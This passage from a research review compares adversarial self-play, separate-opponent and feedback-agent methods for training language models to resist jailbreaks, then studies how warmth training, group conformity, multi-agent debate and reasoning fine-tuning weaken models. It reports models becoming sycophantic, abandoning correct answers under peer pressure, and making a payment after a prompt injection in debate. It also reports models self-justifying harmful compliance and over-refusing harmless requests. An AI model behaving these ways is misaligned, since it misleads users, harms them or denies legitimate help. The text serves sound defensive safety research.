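| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker gets the opposite score. It also gets a bonus if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, which discourages it from turning a harmful request into a harmless one or the reverse. Both roles get a small reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer.

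The harmless seeds prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything. If every prompt were harmful, a defender that always refused would score the maximum of 2 each time. When half the prompts are harmless, that defender averages 1, while one that refuses only the harmful prompts averages 2. The attacker is also rewarded when the defender refuses a harmless prompt, which encourages it to make harmless prompts look suspicious.

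The training set has 26,000 seeds, half of them harmful. Half of each kind go to the attacker for rewriting, and the rest go straight to the defender so that it also trains on unaltered requests. After each batch of rounds, a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the shared weights using the rewards from both roles. Because the two roles have opposing objectives, the researchers rescale each role's rewards separately, which they found critical.

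Training only on this game made the models worse at ordinary conversation. Liu, Jiang and colleagues therefore added fine-tuning on 30,000 harmless prompts, with answers the model had written before the game began. The answers did not come from a stronger model, so distillation from one cannot explain the results.

### Self-play against training on fixed prompts

The most useful control trains only the defender, on a fixed set of prompts, with the same auxiliary fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5 14B, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests was 74.2% at the start, 50.5% after training on fixed prompts and 37.2% after self-play. The table gives the attack success rates for all five models on WildJailbreak and on DAN, the separate collection of human-written jailbreaks:

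| Model | WildJailbreak: start | Fixed | Self-play | DAN: start | Fixed | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 51.7% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 93.7% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

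Self-play did better on WildJailbreak for all five models. On DAN, it did better only for the Llama model whose refusals had been removed beforehand. The training seeds came from WildJailbreak, so its test prompts were more familiar to the models than DAN's. Self-play also did better for all five models on WildGuardTest, another set of disguised requests, though by less than one point for the ordinary Llama model.

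These figures don't show that the opponent has to adapt. If the control trained only on plain requests, as the paper's appendix suggests, the 13-point gap for Qwen2.5 14B could come from practice with disguised requests, whoever wrote them. The attacker's prompts also gave the self-play model 50% more training examples.

There is better evidence that a changing defender makes the attacks more varied. The researchers trained another attacker against a defender that never changed, then had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into the 35 tactics defined in the WildTeaming research. Against the unchanging defender, 86.3% of attacks used the same tactic, a detailed story around the request. In self-play, the commonest tactic accounted for 29.8%. One can express the variety as an effective number of tactics,

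N = 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

and p is each tactic's share of the attacks. If an attacker used four tactics equally often, N would be 4. It was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker with the unchanging opponent. An attacker that has found one trick that works has little reason to look for another until the defender learns to resist it.

Methods that don't train against an opponent can also protect a model. In the same paper, DAN attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 5.0% of the time after circuit breaking, compared with 21.3% after Self-RedTeam in that test, and the model with circuit breaking refused only slightly more harmless requests. Self-RedTeam did better on WildJailbreak, where attacks succeeded 19.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% for circuit breaking. On Qwen2.5 7B, circuit breaking had almost no effect, while Self-RedTeam worked without any change of settings.

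### The size of the improvement

Liu, Jiang and colleagues report that self-play improved the safety of RLHF-trained models "by up to 95%". That figure matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B on plain harmful requests from WildGuardTest, where the attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. These requests contain no jailbreak, and the model refused most of them before self-play. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the same model's rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, which is a smaller relative reduction (68%) but a much larger one in percentage points.

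Multi-turn attacks remained a serious weakness. X-Teaming, the automated system that plans an attack over several messages, succeeded on 88% of harmful requests to Qwen2.5 7B before self-play and 80% afterwards. For the 14B model, the rate fell from 76% to 66%. The test used only 50 requests, so these drops are four and five requests and could be due to chance. The 3B model improved more convincingly, from 88% to 62%.

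Self-RedTeam did better against attacks that repeatedly rewrite a single prompt, whose success rate against the 14B model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. These adaptive tests compare each model only with its original version, so they don't show whether self-play was better than training on fixed prompts.

Self-play made the models refuse more harmless prompts, though the increase varied by model. Before self-play, Qwen2.5 14B refused 0.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts that look harmful but aren't, and afterwards it refused 3.1%. The rate rose from 1.6% to 6.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.8% to 19.4% for the Llama version without refusals. When that version was trained on fixed prompts instead, the rate was 10.6%, so some of its extra resistance after self-play may be reluctance to answer.

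After self-play, the models were also worse at following precise instructions, such as a limit on length. On IFEval, which checks such instructions automatically, Qwen2.5 14B's score fell from 80.4% to 74.3%, and Llama's from 77.3% to 69.3%. The fixed-prompt controls lost about as much, so training against an opponent probably didn't cause the drop. Without written reasoning or auxiliary fine-tuning, the self-play version of Qwen2.5 14B scored 79.9%, which suggests that the reasoning format caused most of the loss. But Llama needed the reasoning to avoid refusing too many harmless prompts. Without it, attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded only 2.4% of the time, but the model refused 47.2% of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

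AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 model to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. On this benchmark, Qwen2.5 14B's win rate rose from 36.9% to 38.1%, while Llama's fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Without the auxiliary fine-tuning, the 14B model's win rate was 21.0%.

### The judge and two outside tests

WildGuard supplied the rewards in training and also scored many of the finished models' answers, so a model could have learned to get good scores from WildGuard without becoming safer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues offer three replies.

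They trained Qwen2.5 7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and still scored it with WildGuard. It did better on eight of 11 safety measures than the version trained with WildGuard, which would be expected to do better if the models were overfitting to their judge. They also point out that Self-RedTeam reduced the success of the adaptive attacks, which other judges scored.

Their third reply is weaker. They say Self-RedTeam improved on all four benchmarks that come with their own labels. But those labels only specify whether the model should refuse each prompt, and someone or something must still decide whether it did. Llama's score on one of the four, StrongREJECT, also fell slightly, from 97.1% to 95.8%.

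Two groups with rival methods have since tested the released Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5 7B. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, used GPT-4o as the judge. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, used Qwen3Guard. The table shows attack success rates before and after Self-RedTeam:

| Test | Original paper | Paulus and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
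|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 70.1% → 44.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 22.0% | 36.5% → 25.5% |
| HarmBench attacks | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 16.8% | 36.3% → 23.7% |
| DAN | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 32.7% → 32.3% |

Both groups confirmed a substantial improvement on three of the four tests but found no meaningful improvement on the fourth, DAN. The three confirmed gains are good evidence that the model did not merely learn to score well on WildGuard. Both groups had an interest in Self-RedTeam doing worse than their own method, but that would not explain why they confirmed these gains.

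Wen and colleagues also repeated the X-Teaming test. The share of requests for which at least one of ten attack strategies worked fell from 94.9% to 89.9%. The share of all adversarial prompts that succeeded hardly changed, going from 50.7% to 50.4%.

### Separate opponents

Paulus and colleagues argue that one set of weights should not serve as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is not a safe defender. The defender role can also interfere with the attacker role. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that their Llama attacker refused about a quarter of its rewriting tasks, while the Qwen attackers almost never refused.

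AdvGame, a method from Paulus and colleagues, trains separate attacker and defender models at the same time. It rewards the attacker for getting the defender to help with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. The two models' goals are not exact opposites, because if the attacker gained whatever the defender lost, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which would teach the defender little about safety.

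In AdvGame, the defender should ideally respond to a harmful request with a deflection, which gives safe information on a related subject. Self-RedTeam's scoring table, by contrast, gives no points for a safe answer that isn't a refusal.

Paulus and colleagues had AdvGame's judge compare answers in pairs because language models are unreliable at scoring an answer on its own. The attacker writes two versions of a seed, and the defender gives two answers to each. For each version, the judge picks the better answer, and the defender learns from that choice through a form of direct preference optimisation. The judge also picks the more successful version, and the attacker learns from that choice in the same way. A version that changes the seed's meaning loses to one that keeps it. To make training steadier, AdvGame generates the prompts and answers with copies of both models whose weights are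 averaged over recent steps.

The table gives their results, with GPT-4o as the judge. They trained the Llama version of Self-RedTeam themselves from its published code.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench attacks | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 36.3% | 31.6% | 0% |
| + Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.3% | 16.8% | 1.6% |
| + AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
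| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 49.3% | 25.0% | 1.2% |
| + Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 32.3% | 14.9% | 27.2% |
| + AdvGame | 6.4% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 30.1% |

AdvGame made Qwen much more robust than Self-RedTeam did, with a modest increase in over-refusal. On Llama, the models trained with either method refused more than a quarter of the harmless lookalikes, and DAN still succeeded 42.0% of the time after AdvGame. But AdvGame's Llama model answered slightly more of the harmless questions in XSTest, another over-refusal test, than the original model did (88.0% against 84.4%). Its over-refusal seems to be worst when a harmless request looks like a jailbreak.

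AdvGame also made the model more resistant to some adaptive attacks. PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt, succeeded on 45.0% of requests to the original Qwen model, 37.2% after Self-RedTeam training and 7.2% after AdvGame training. An algorithm that searches for strings of text succeeded about equally often after either method, at 25.3% for AdvGame and 23.4% for Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues had trained the AdvGame model only against attacks in readable language.

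The comparison between AdvGame and Self-RedTeam does not isolate the effect of separate models or of goals that are not exact opposites, because the two also differed in the amount of computation and the size of the judge. AdvGame trained on 16 specialised chips for up to 48 hours, or at most 768 chip-hours. Self-RedTeam used four chips of the same type for about two to four hours, or at most about 16 chip-hours. AdvGame's judge for the Qwen experiments had 32 billion weights, several times as many as Self-RedTeam's.

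In MAGIC, Wen and colleagues also use separate models but train them in turns. They freeze the attacker while the defender learns, then freeze the defender while the attacker learns. The model in training produces a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward counts relative to the others:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

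If four answers to one attack receive rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −2, the average is 1. Training then makes the three good answers somewhat more likely and the bad one much less likely. If all four receive 2, every reward equals the average, and the defender learns nothing from that attack. The defender therefore needs attacks that sometimes work.

MAGIC's attacker starts with more skill than Self-RedTeam's. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on disguised harmless prompts and on 8,800 attacks, which used 20 rewriting strategies and came with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the training that followed, the attacker began to combine strategies, such as role-play with translation. For safety and refusal, its reward is the exact opposite of the defender's, as in Self-RedTeam. MAGIC's theorem requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the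 attacker never sends, which closes one gap in Liu, Jiang and colleagues' guarantee.

MAGIC reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5 7B from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak and from 32.7% to 4.3% on DAN, as judged by Qwen3Guard. The model refused 3.2% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The X-Teaming attack still succeeded on 85.4% of requests.

Qwen3Guard had also supplied the rewards in MAGIC's training, and the results were less favourable with GPT-4o as the judge. On plain HarmBench requests, the original model's attack success rate was 25.0% with Qwen3Guard as judge and 25.6% with GPT-4o. After MAGIC training, it was 1.9% with Qwen3Guard and 13.4% with GPT-4o. Overfitting to Qwen3Guard could explain this gap, but there are other possible explanations, because the two tests used different software and a similar gap appeared for Self-RedTeam, which had trained with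 WildGuard. With GPT-4o as judge, MAGIC was still more robust than Self-RedTeam against PAIR (25.3% versus 31.9% attack success), but that difference is much smaller than the one on WildJailbreak.

### Does the opponent have to adapt?

Both groups tested what happens when the attacker stops learning, which is closer to the question than Self-RedTeam's fixed-prompt control. Paulus and colleagues trained one AdvGame attacker to produce prompts in the right format but not to get better at jailbreaking. The table compares this with two other changes to the method on Qwen2.5 7B:

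| Version of AdvGame | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5% | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Attacker does not learn to jailbreak | 16.6% | 15.0% | 5.1% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 30.8% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| No averaged copies | 49.5% | 25.0% | 19.9% |

In AdvGame, letting the attacker learn during training cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by about half. Comparing answers in pairs and using averaged copies of the model made a bigger difference, and neither depends on interaction between attacker and defender. Even when its attacker did not learn, AdvGame was far more robust than Self-RedTeam.

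MAGIC's results point partly the other way. Wen and colleagues froze their attacker after its initial fine-tuning and trained only the defender. They also tried training without an attacker, and a game whose attacker had no initial fine-tuning:

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless lookalikes refused | XSTest harmless questions refused | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
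| None | 70.1% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 33.7% |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 50.4% | 0.4% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 8.4% | 18.8% | 23.5% |
| Attacker without initial fine-tuning | 8.0% | 12.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 33.2% |

The model trained against a frozen attacker resisted more attacks than full MAGIC, but it refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers in general. An attacker that keeps learning may therefore help a defender more with telling harmful requests from harmless ones than with resisting attacks. This is uncertain because each method has only one result for each measure. If full MAGIC were made cautious enough to match the frozen-attacker model's 12.7% attack success rate, it might refuse either fewer or more harmless requests than that model.

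The two frozen attackers also differed in strength. AdvGame's attacker had never learned to jailbreak, so its prompts were weak as well as unchanging. MAGIC's had learned 20 strategies before training began, and the defender that faced it became very resistant to attack. An attacker's strength may matter more than whether it adapts. Neither comparison settles the question, because neither trains a fresh defender on an adaptive attacker's recorded prompts in the same order.

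### A partner instead of an opponent

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, a method in which the second model tries to help the first. A conversation agent drafts an answer. A feedback agent reads the draft, reasons privately and decides whether the draft is unsafe and whether it refuses a harmless request. If the feedback agent finds either fault, it sends written advice and the conversation agent revises the draft. Otherwise the draft goes to the user unchanged. The experiments allowed one round of feedback.

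For example, a user asks how to steal someone's heart, and the conversation agent refuses to help with theft. The feedback agent labels this an over-refusal, explains that the phrase is about romance, and suggests offering dating advice. The conversation agent then writes a useful answer.

Both agents start as copies of Llama 3.1 8B and learn by reinforcement learning. The conversation agent's reward, R, is 1 if a judge considers its answer both safe and free of over-refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward is

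α × (R_after − R_before) × L + λ × L + γ × F

Here L is 1 if the feedback agent's two labels agree with the judge's and 0 if they don't, F is 1 if its output has the right format, and α, λ and γ are weights. In the example, the draft scores 0 and the revision 1, so the feedback agent earns α for the improvement, plus λ for correct labels and γ for the format. If its advice had changed nothing, it would earn only λ + γ.

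Zhang and colleagues intend the first term to penalise advice that makes a draft worse, but the rest of the formula seems to prevent this. A draft can only get worse if it was already good (R_before = 1). The feedback agent gives advice only after labelling a draft faulty, so if it advises on a good draft, its label was wrong, L is 0 and there is no penalty.

In the first stage, which trains only the feedback agent, a false alarm still lowers the agent's reward by λ, because it forfeits the reward for correct labels. In the second stage, when both agents learn, the researchers set λ to zero so that the feedback agent does not simply learn that most drafts are good. A false alarm then no longer directly lowers its reward. This may help explain why it intervened on 43.1% of the harmless but sensitive prompts in OR-Bench after the second stage, up from 29.9% after the first.

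The training prompts came from WildJailbreak and OR-Bench. The next table gives average rates over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless prompts:

| Setup | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| + Llama Guard 4, a guardrail | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained on the reward R | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| The same model + Llama Guard 4 | 5.3% | 14.9% |
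| Two untrained agents | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Correct labels as feedback, no training | 7.0% | 16.6% |
| Trained feedback agent only | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The guardrail reduced harmful answers but increased over-refusal, since it can only block an answer. WaltzRL reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal, because feedback can repair an answer. Attack success fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on WildJailbreak, and over-refusal fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on OR-Bench.

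WaltzRL's advantage over a single model trained on the same reward was mostly in resisting attacks. Its average over-refusal rate was only slightly lower, at 7.6% compared with 8.6%. The advantage in resisting attacks also held on FORTRESS, a prompt collection not used in training, where attacks succeeded 40.4% of the time against the original model, 22.8% against the single trained model and 6.2% against WaltzRL.

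Much of the improvement came without any training. Both error rates halved when one untrained copy of Llama reviewed another's drafts. This supports the value of feedback and revision, the second ingredient in the isolation argument, though the reviewer was the same model with different instructions. A control in which the single trained model reviewed its own drafts could show whether joint training adds any benefit beyond that of reviewing drafts.

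Zhang and colleagues also conclude that detailed advice matters, because WaltzRL did better than a version in which the conversation agent received a standard sentence based on the correct labels. But the conversation agent in that version was untrained. It is fairer to compare that version with one that pairs the trained feedback agent with an untrained conversation agent. Each error rate was only about two points lower with the detailed advice than with the standard sentence. The feedback agent had no access to the correct labels, though, so detailed advice may help somewhat more than this difference indicates.

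WaltzRL's figures cannot be compared directly with those of the adversarial methods. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 8B's rate on WildJailbreak's disguised requests is 39.0% in Zhang and colleagues' paper, 58.6% in Paulus and colleagues', 65.9% in Wen and colleagues' and 67.5% in Liu, Jiang and colleagues', so the differences must come from the testing.

### The second agent at answer time

Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC use the attacker only in training. What the defender learns is stored in its weights, and it is tested alone. WaltzRL runs both agents when a user asks a question, so its results apply to the two agents together.

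The feedback agent still seems to be needed after training. Zhang and colleagues report that revised answers earned notably higher rewards than first drafts even at the end of training. Training only the feedback agent, and not the conversation agent, cut average attack success from 26.5% to 5.1%. Training both agents lowered it only slightly further, to 3.7%, but cut over-refusal from 14.2% to 7.6%. Most of the protection against attacks can therefore come from the feedback agent, while training the conversation agent mainly reduces needless refusals.

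A developer who removed the feedback agent to save money would probably lose some of this protection. Attacks succeeded 12.2% of the time against the single model trained on the same reward. That rate is a rough estimate for the conversation agent alone, which was trained differently and might do better or worse.

If the second agent is kept, it has to read every draft, but it lets most of them through without revision. After training, it asked for a revision on only 6.7% of AlpacaEval's ordinary prompts, down from 42.6%, and it intervened on less than half of the attacks and sensitive prompts. Training the conversation agent left its general knowledge and instruction-following almost unchanged, although the training data included no ordinary requests.

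Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker now has to fool two models instead of one. But the three sets of attacks in their main results are static, so the results do not measure how well the pair would withstand an attacker who studied the feedback agent and wrote prompts to mislead it.

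## Evidence that social training and group discussion can weaken models

WaltzRL made answers safer by having one model advise another. But a model that responds to others can also follow bad advice. Training in social behaviour can also have side effects that tests of social skill would miss.

### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to sound warmer: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. For training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with real users to be friendlier and more empathetic without changing their content. This taught the models a social manner more than it trained them through social interaction, because nobody reacted to the rewritten replies.

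The researchers then tested the models on trivia, medical knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised those rates by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, and to 11 points when they suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of Australia? I think it's Sydney."

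To test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on a "cold" version with direct, concise and unemotional replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the original models' to 3 points higher. This is good evidence that the style of the replies mattered, but weaker evidence that warmth itself caused the errors, because warm and cold replies may differ in other ways and the cold version of GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate.

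The warm and original models refused AdvBench's direct harmful requests at similar rates. The test included no jailbreaks, so the models could still differ on those. The training data may also have helped preserve refusals. The researchers drew equally from six types of conversation, one of which was refusals, so the models trained on roughly 270 refusal conversations.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion about accuracy. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and added a control that left the chatbot's original replies as they were. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on three sets of questions that both studies used:

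| Model | Replies in training | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Warm | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | Warm | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Original | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Warm | −2 | −5 | −9 |

On average, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mismatch between long, casual chats and the short factual questions in the tests.

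Both results could hold for the models tested, because small models may lose accuracy after any fine-tuning on such chats. Two of Shi and colleagues' three models had only 8 billion weights, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues left their two smallest models out of the cold control. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B was the only warm model that also lost general knowledge.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models on two versions of a set of 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests. One version was always warm, and the other adapted its tone to the subject. Training on the always-warm version lowered scores on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs. Llama fell from 0.50 to 0.27, Qwen from 0.31 to 0.22 and DeepSeek from 0.68 to 0.55. With the adaptive version, they scored higher, at 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62 respectively.

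*FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were still often sycophantic by default, agreeing too readily with users. Instructing the models to put accuracy first reduced this in all eight, but seven then failed more often to reassure users who deserved it.

### Giving in to a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and some people repeated it. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted the experiment to language models with a benchmark called BenchForm, which has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly about reasoning.

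A model first answers each question alone. It then answers again after reading the answers of six other agents, which the researchers control. In the simplest version, all six are wrong. In the "trust" version, the six give right answers in earlier rounds and a wrong one in the last. The "doubt" version reverses this, so the group has a bad record but is right when it counts. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly alone and then got wrong in the group:

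| Model | Group wrong | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The last column measures distrust, although Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates. It shows how often the model drops a right answer it had reached alone, even though the group now gives the same answer. Small models were often more suggestible. When all six agents were wrong, Qwen2 7B gave up 95.3% of its right answers.

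Some of these changes could be random, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) provides evidence that the group influences them. When 23 open models abandoned a correct answer, they mostly switched to the group's answer. They did so on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that required recalling a fact without options.

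The effect of group size depends on whether anyone disagrees. Weng and colleagues kept the number of agents at six and varied how many gave the same answer. When the majority shrank from six to three, the rate at which Llama 3 70B followed the group in the doubt version fell from 69.9% to 32.6%. But in the trust version, a single dissenter raised Qwen2 72B's rate from about 30% to 40%.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found a similar pattern with seven peers. Models with at least 27 billion weights conformed 7.1% of the time when nobody dissented, and less with each dissenter who supported the right answer. The smallest group, only two models with up to 4 billion weights, conformed 27.8% of the time with no dissenters, 29.2% with one and 3.5% with four, which left the wrong answer without a majority.

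Pressure on a model to conform does not keep rising as the group grows. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times, to show which word it used most often and any alternatives. It then chose between two words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the one it chose less often.

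When a model had to choose between its favourite word and another it had often written itself, one participant shifted the model's answers towards the other word by 22 percentage points on average, and ten participants shifted them by 49. With ten participants, the shift was 30 points for a word close in meaning that the model had never written, and zero for a word far in meaning. Increasing the group from five to ten changed the average shift by less than three points. Many of these sentences have more than one good answer, so switching to another plausible word is not necessarily a mistake. The results suggest that current models change their answers mainly where they were already undecided.

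*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) also found no trend in conformity across groups of 10 to 40 agents running on GPT-4o mini. However, the agents were instructed to fit in, which partly explains why 55% to 65% of them conformed.

None of these studies compared a model before and after social-interaction training, so they identify a risk of such training but don't measure its effect. Agents in a simulated society might agree on a mistake and pass it on to the model being trained. A model that learns to revise its answers whenever others object might also learn to abandon good ones.

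Simple remedies have mixed results. When Weng and colleagues asked models to recheck their answers, Llama 3 70B's rate in the trust version fell from 44.4% to 22.8%, but Qwen2 72B's rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. *Conformity Mitigations* reports that methods that help a model resist wrong peers also tend to make it less willing to accept correct ones. Persuasion-Balanced Training may help because it teaches models to do both, but its tests did not include groups like these.

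### Debate before an answer

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same prompt, read one another's answers and revise their own. This method requires no training, but it can spread a bad answer as well as a correct one.

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, found both effects in older models. They gave some agents instructions to be harmless and set others up to be harmful, then sent them prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be offensive. The table shows the average scores before the debate and after two rounds:

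| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless Llama 2 chat, harmful uncensored Llama 2 | 0.279 → 0.358 | 0.620 → 0.426 |
| Two harmful uncensored Llama 2 models | 0.619 → 0.519 | 0.619 → 0.532 |
| Neutral text-davinci-003, harmful text-davinci-003 | 0.198 → 0.671 | 0.672 → 0.826 |

With a harmless partner, the harmful Llama agent improved by more than the partner deteriorated. The partner helped, because when the harmful agent reviewed its own answers alone, its offensiveness score fell only to 0.527. Two harmful agents did about as well as one reviewing its own answers. The neutral text-davinci-003 agent had no instruction to be harmless, and its answers became almost as offensive as its partner's had been at the start. The two kinds of pair used different models, so the missing instruction may not be the only reason for the different results. The classifier measured offensiveness,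 so it could miss a politely worded answer that helps someone commit a crime.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on a single agent with the same attacks on five agents that debated for one round. A separate orchestrator model assigned the task and wrote the final answer. Most tests used GPT-4o. Debate slightly reduced the success of jailbreaks, to 0.88 times the single-agent rate. It gave more protection against false documents planted in three agents' reference material, which produced wrong answers at 0.74 times the single-agent rate. The orchestrator could compare the agents' evidence and sometimes sided with a well-supported minority.

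Debate was more dangerous when the agents could act. In office tasks with tools, it strengthened prompt injections on 11 of 12 measures. In one case, the agents were asked to update an address, and an injection directed them to a file containing a payment request. An agent working alone read the file but made no payment. In the debate, two of the five agents at first recommended paying. After one round all five did, and the system sent the money.

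An attacker can also target the debate itself. *Amplified Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that debating models were more prone to harmful output than single models, and that an attack designed for debates raised average harmfulness from 28.14% to 80.34%. MADBench's jailbreaks were not designed to spread through a discussion, which may explain why debate resisted them better.

Stronger models resist some of this pressure. When three of the five agents in MADBench colluded on a wrong answer, the final answer changed from right to wrong on 28.3% of tasks with GPT-4o (15 of 53) and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra (two of 61). At most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with a right answer switched to a wrong one, so the colluding agents changed the final answer mainly by influencing the orchestrator.

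The case for debate is therefore strongest when at least one agent is reliably safe and the output is only text. WaltzRL meets the first condition better than ordinary debate does, because it trains its second agent to recognise unsafe drafts.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when the data contain nothing harmful or social. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data could make it refuse fewer harmful requests.

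Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that training models to reason about mathematics or computer code can also make them more likely to give harmful responses. They tested open models with between 0.6 and 32 billion weights on 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Attack success rates rose from below 5% before the reasoning training to between 60% and 95% afterwards. Some of these responses may have been only mildly harmful, because the judge rated harm from 1 to 5 and the threshold for a success was only 2.

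When asked directly, the models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. But in their written reasoning, they often made up an innocent purpose, for example that someone asking about stealing card details was testing a shop's security. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and it accounted for between 20% and 60% of the successes, depending on the model.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of one model, s1.1 7B. Training had strengthened a pattern associated with compliance, and the excuses weakened another associated with recognising harm. When the researchers restored the second pattern, the model started refusing again. As a remedy, they added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data, and the resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests while keeping its reasoning ability.

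### Why a non-social control is necessary

If fine-tuning on mathematics can change how often a model refuses, researchers cannot isolate the effect of social data by comparing a socially trained model only with its original version. They also need to compare it with a copy of the original fine-tuned on the same amount of non-social data.

To tell whether the social content of training makes a model less safe, researchers need to compare it with a copy trained on non-social data. Suppose attacks succeed against the original model 10% of the time, and 18% of the time after it is trained on 10,000 discussions between agents. If a copy trained instead on 10,000 answers by a single model reaches 30%, the discussions did less damage than the answers. If the copy also reaches 18%, the social content made no difference.

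The same problem affects improvements. If attack success falls from 10% to 4% after both social training and control training, the benefit came from something the two datasets share. SOTOPIA-π had no version trained on non-social data, so its results cannot rule this out. Stable Alignment's single-agent variant comes closer to a suitable control.

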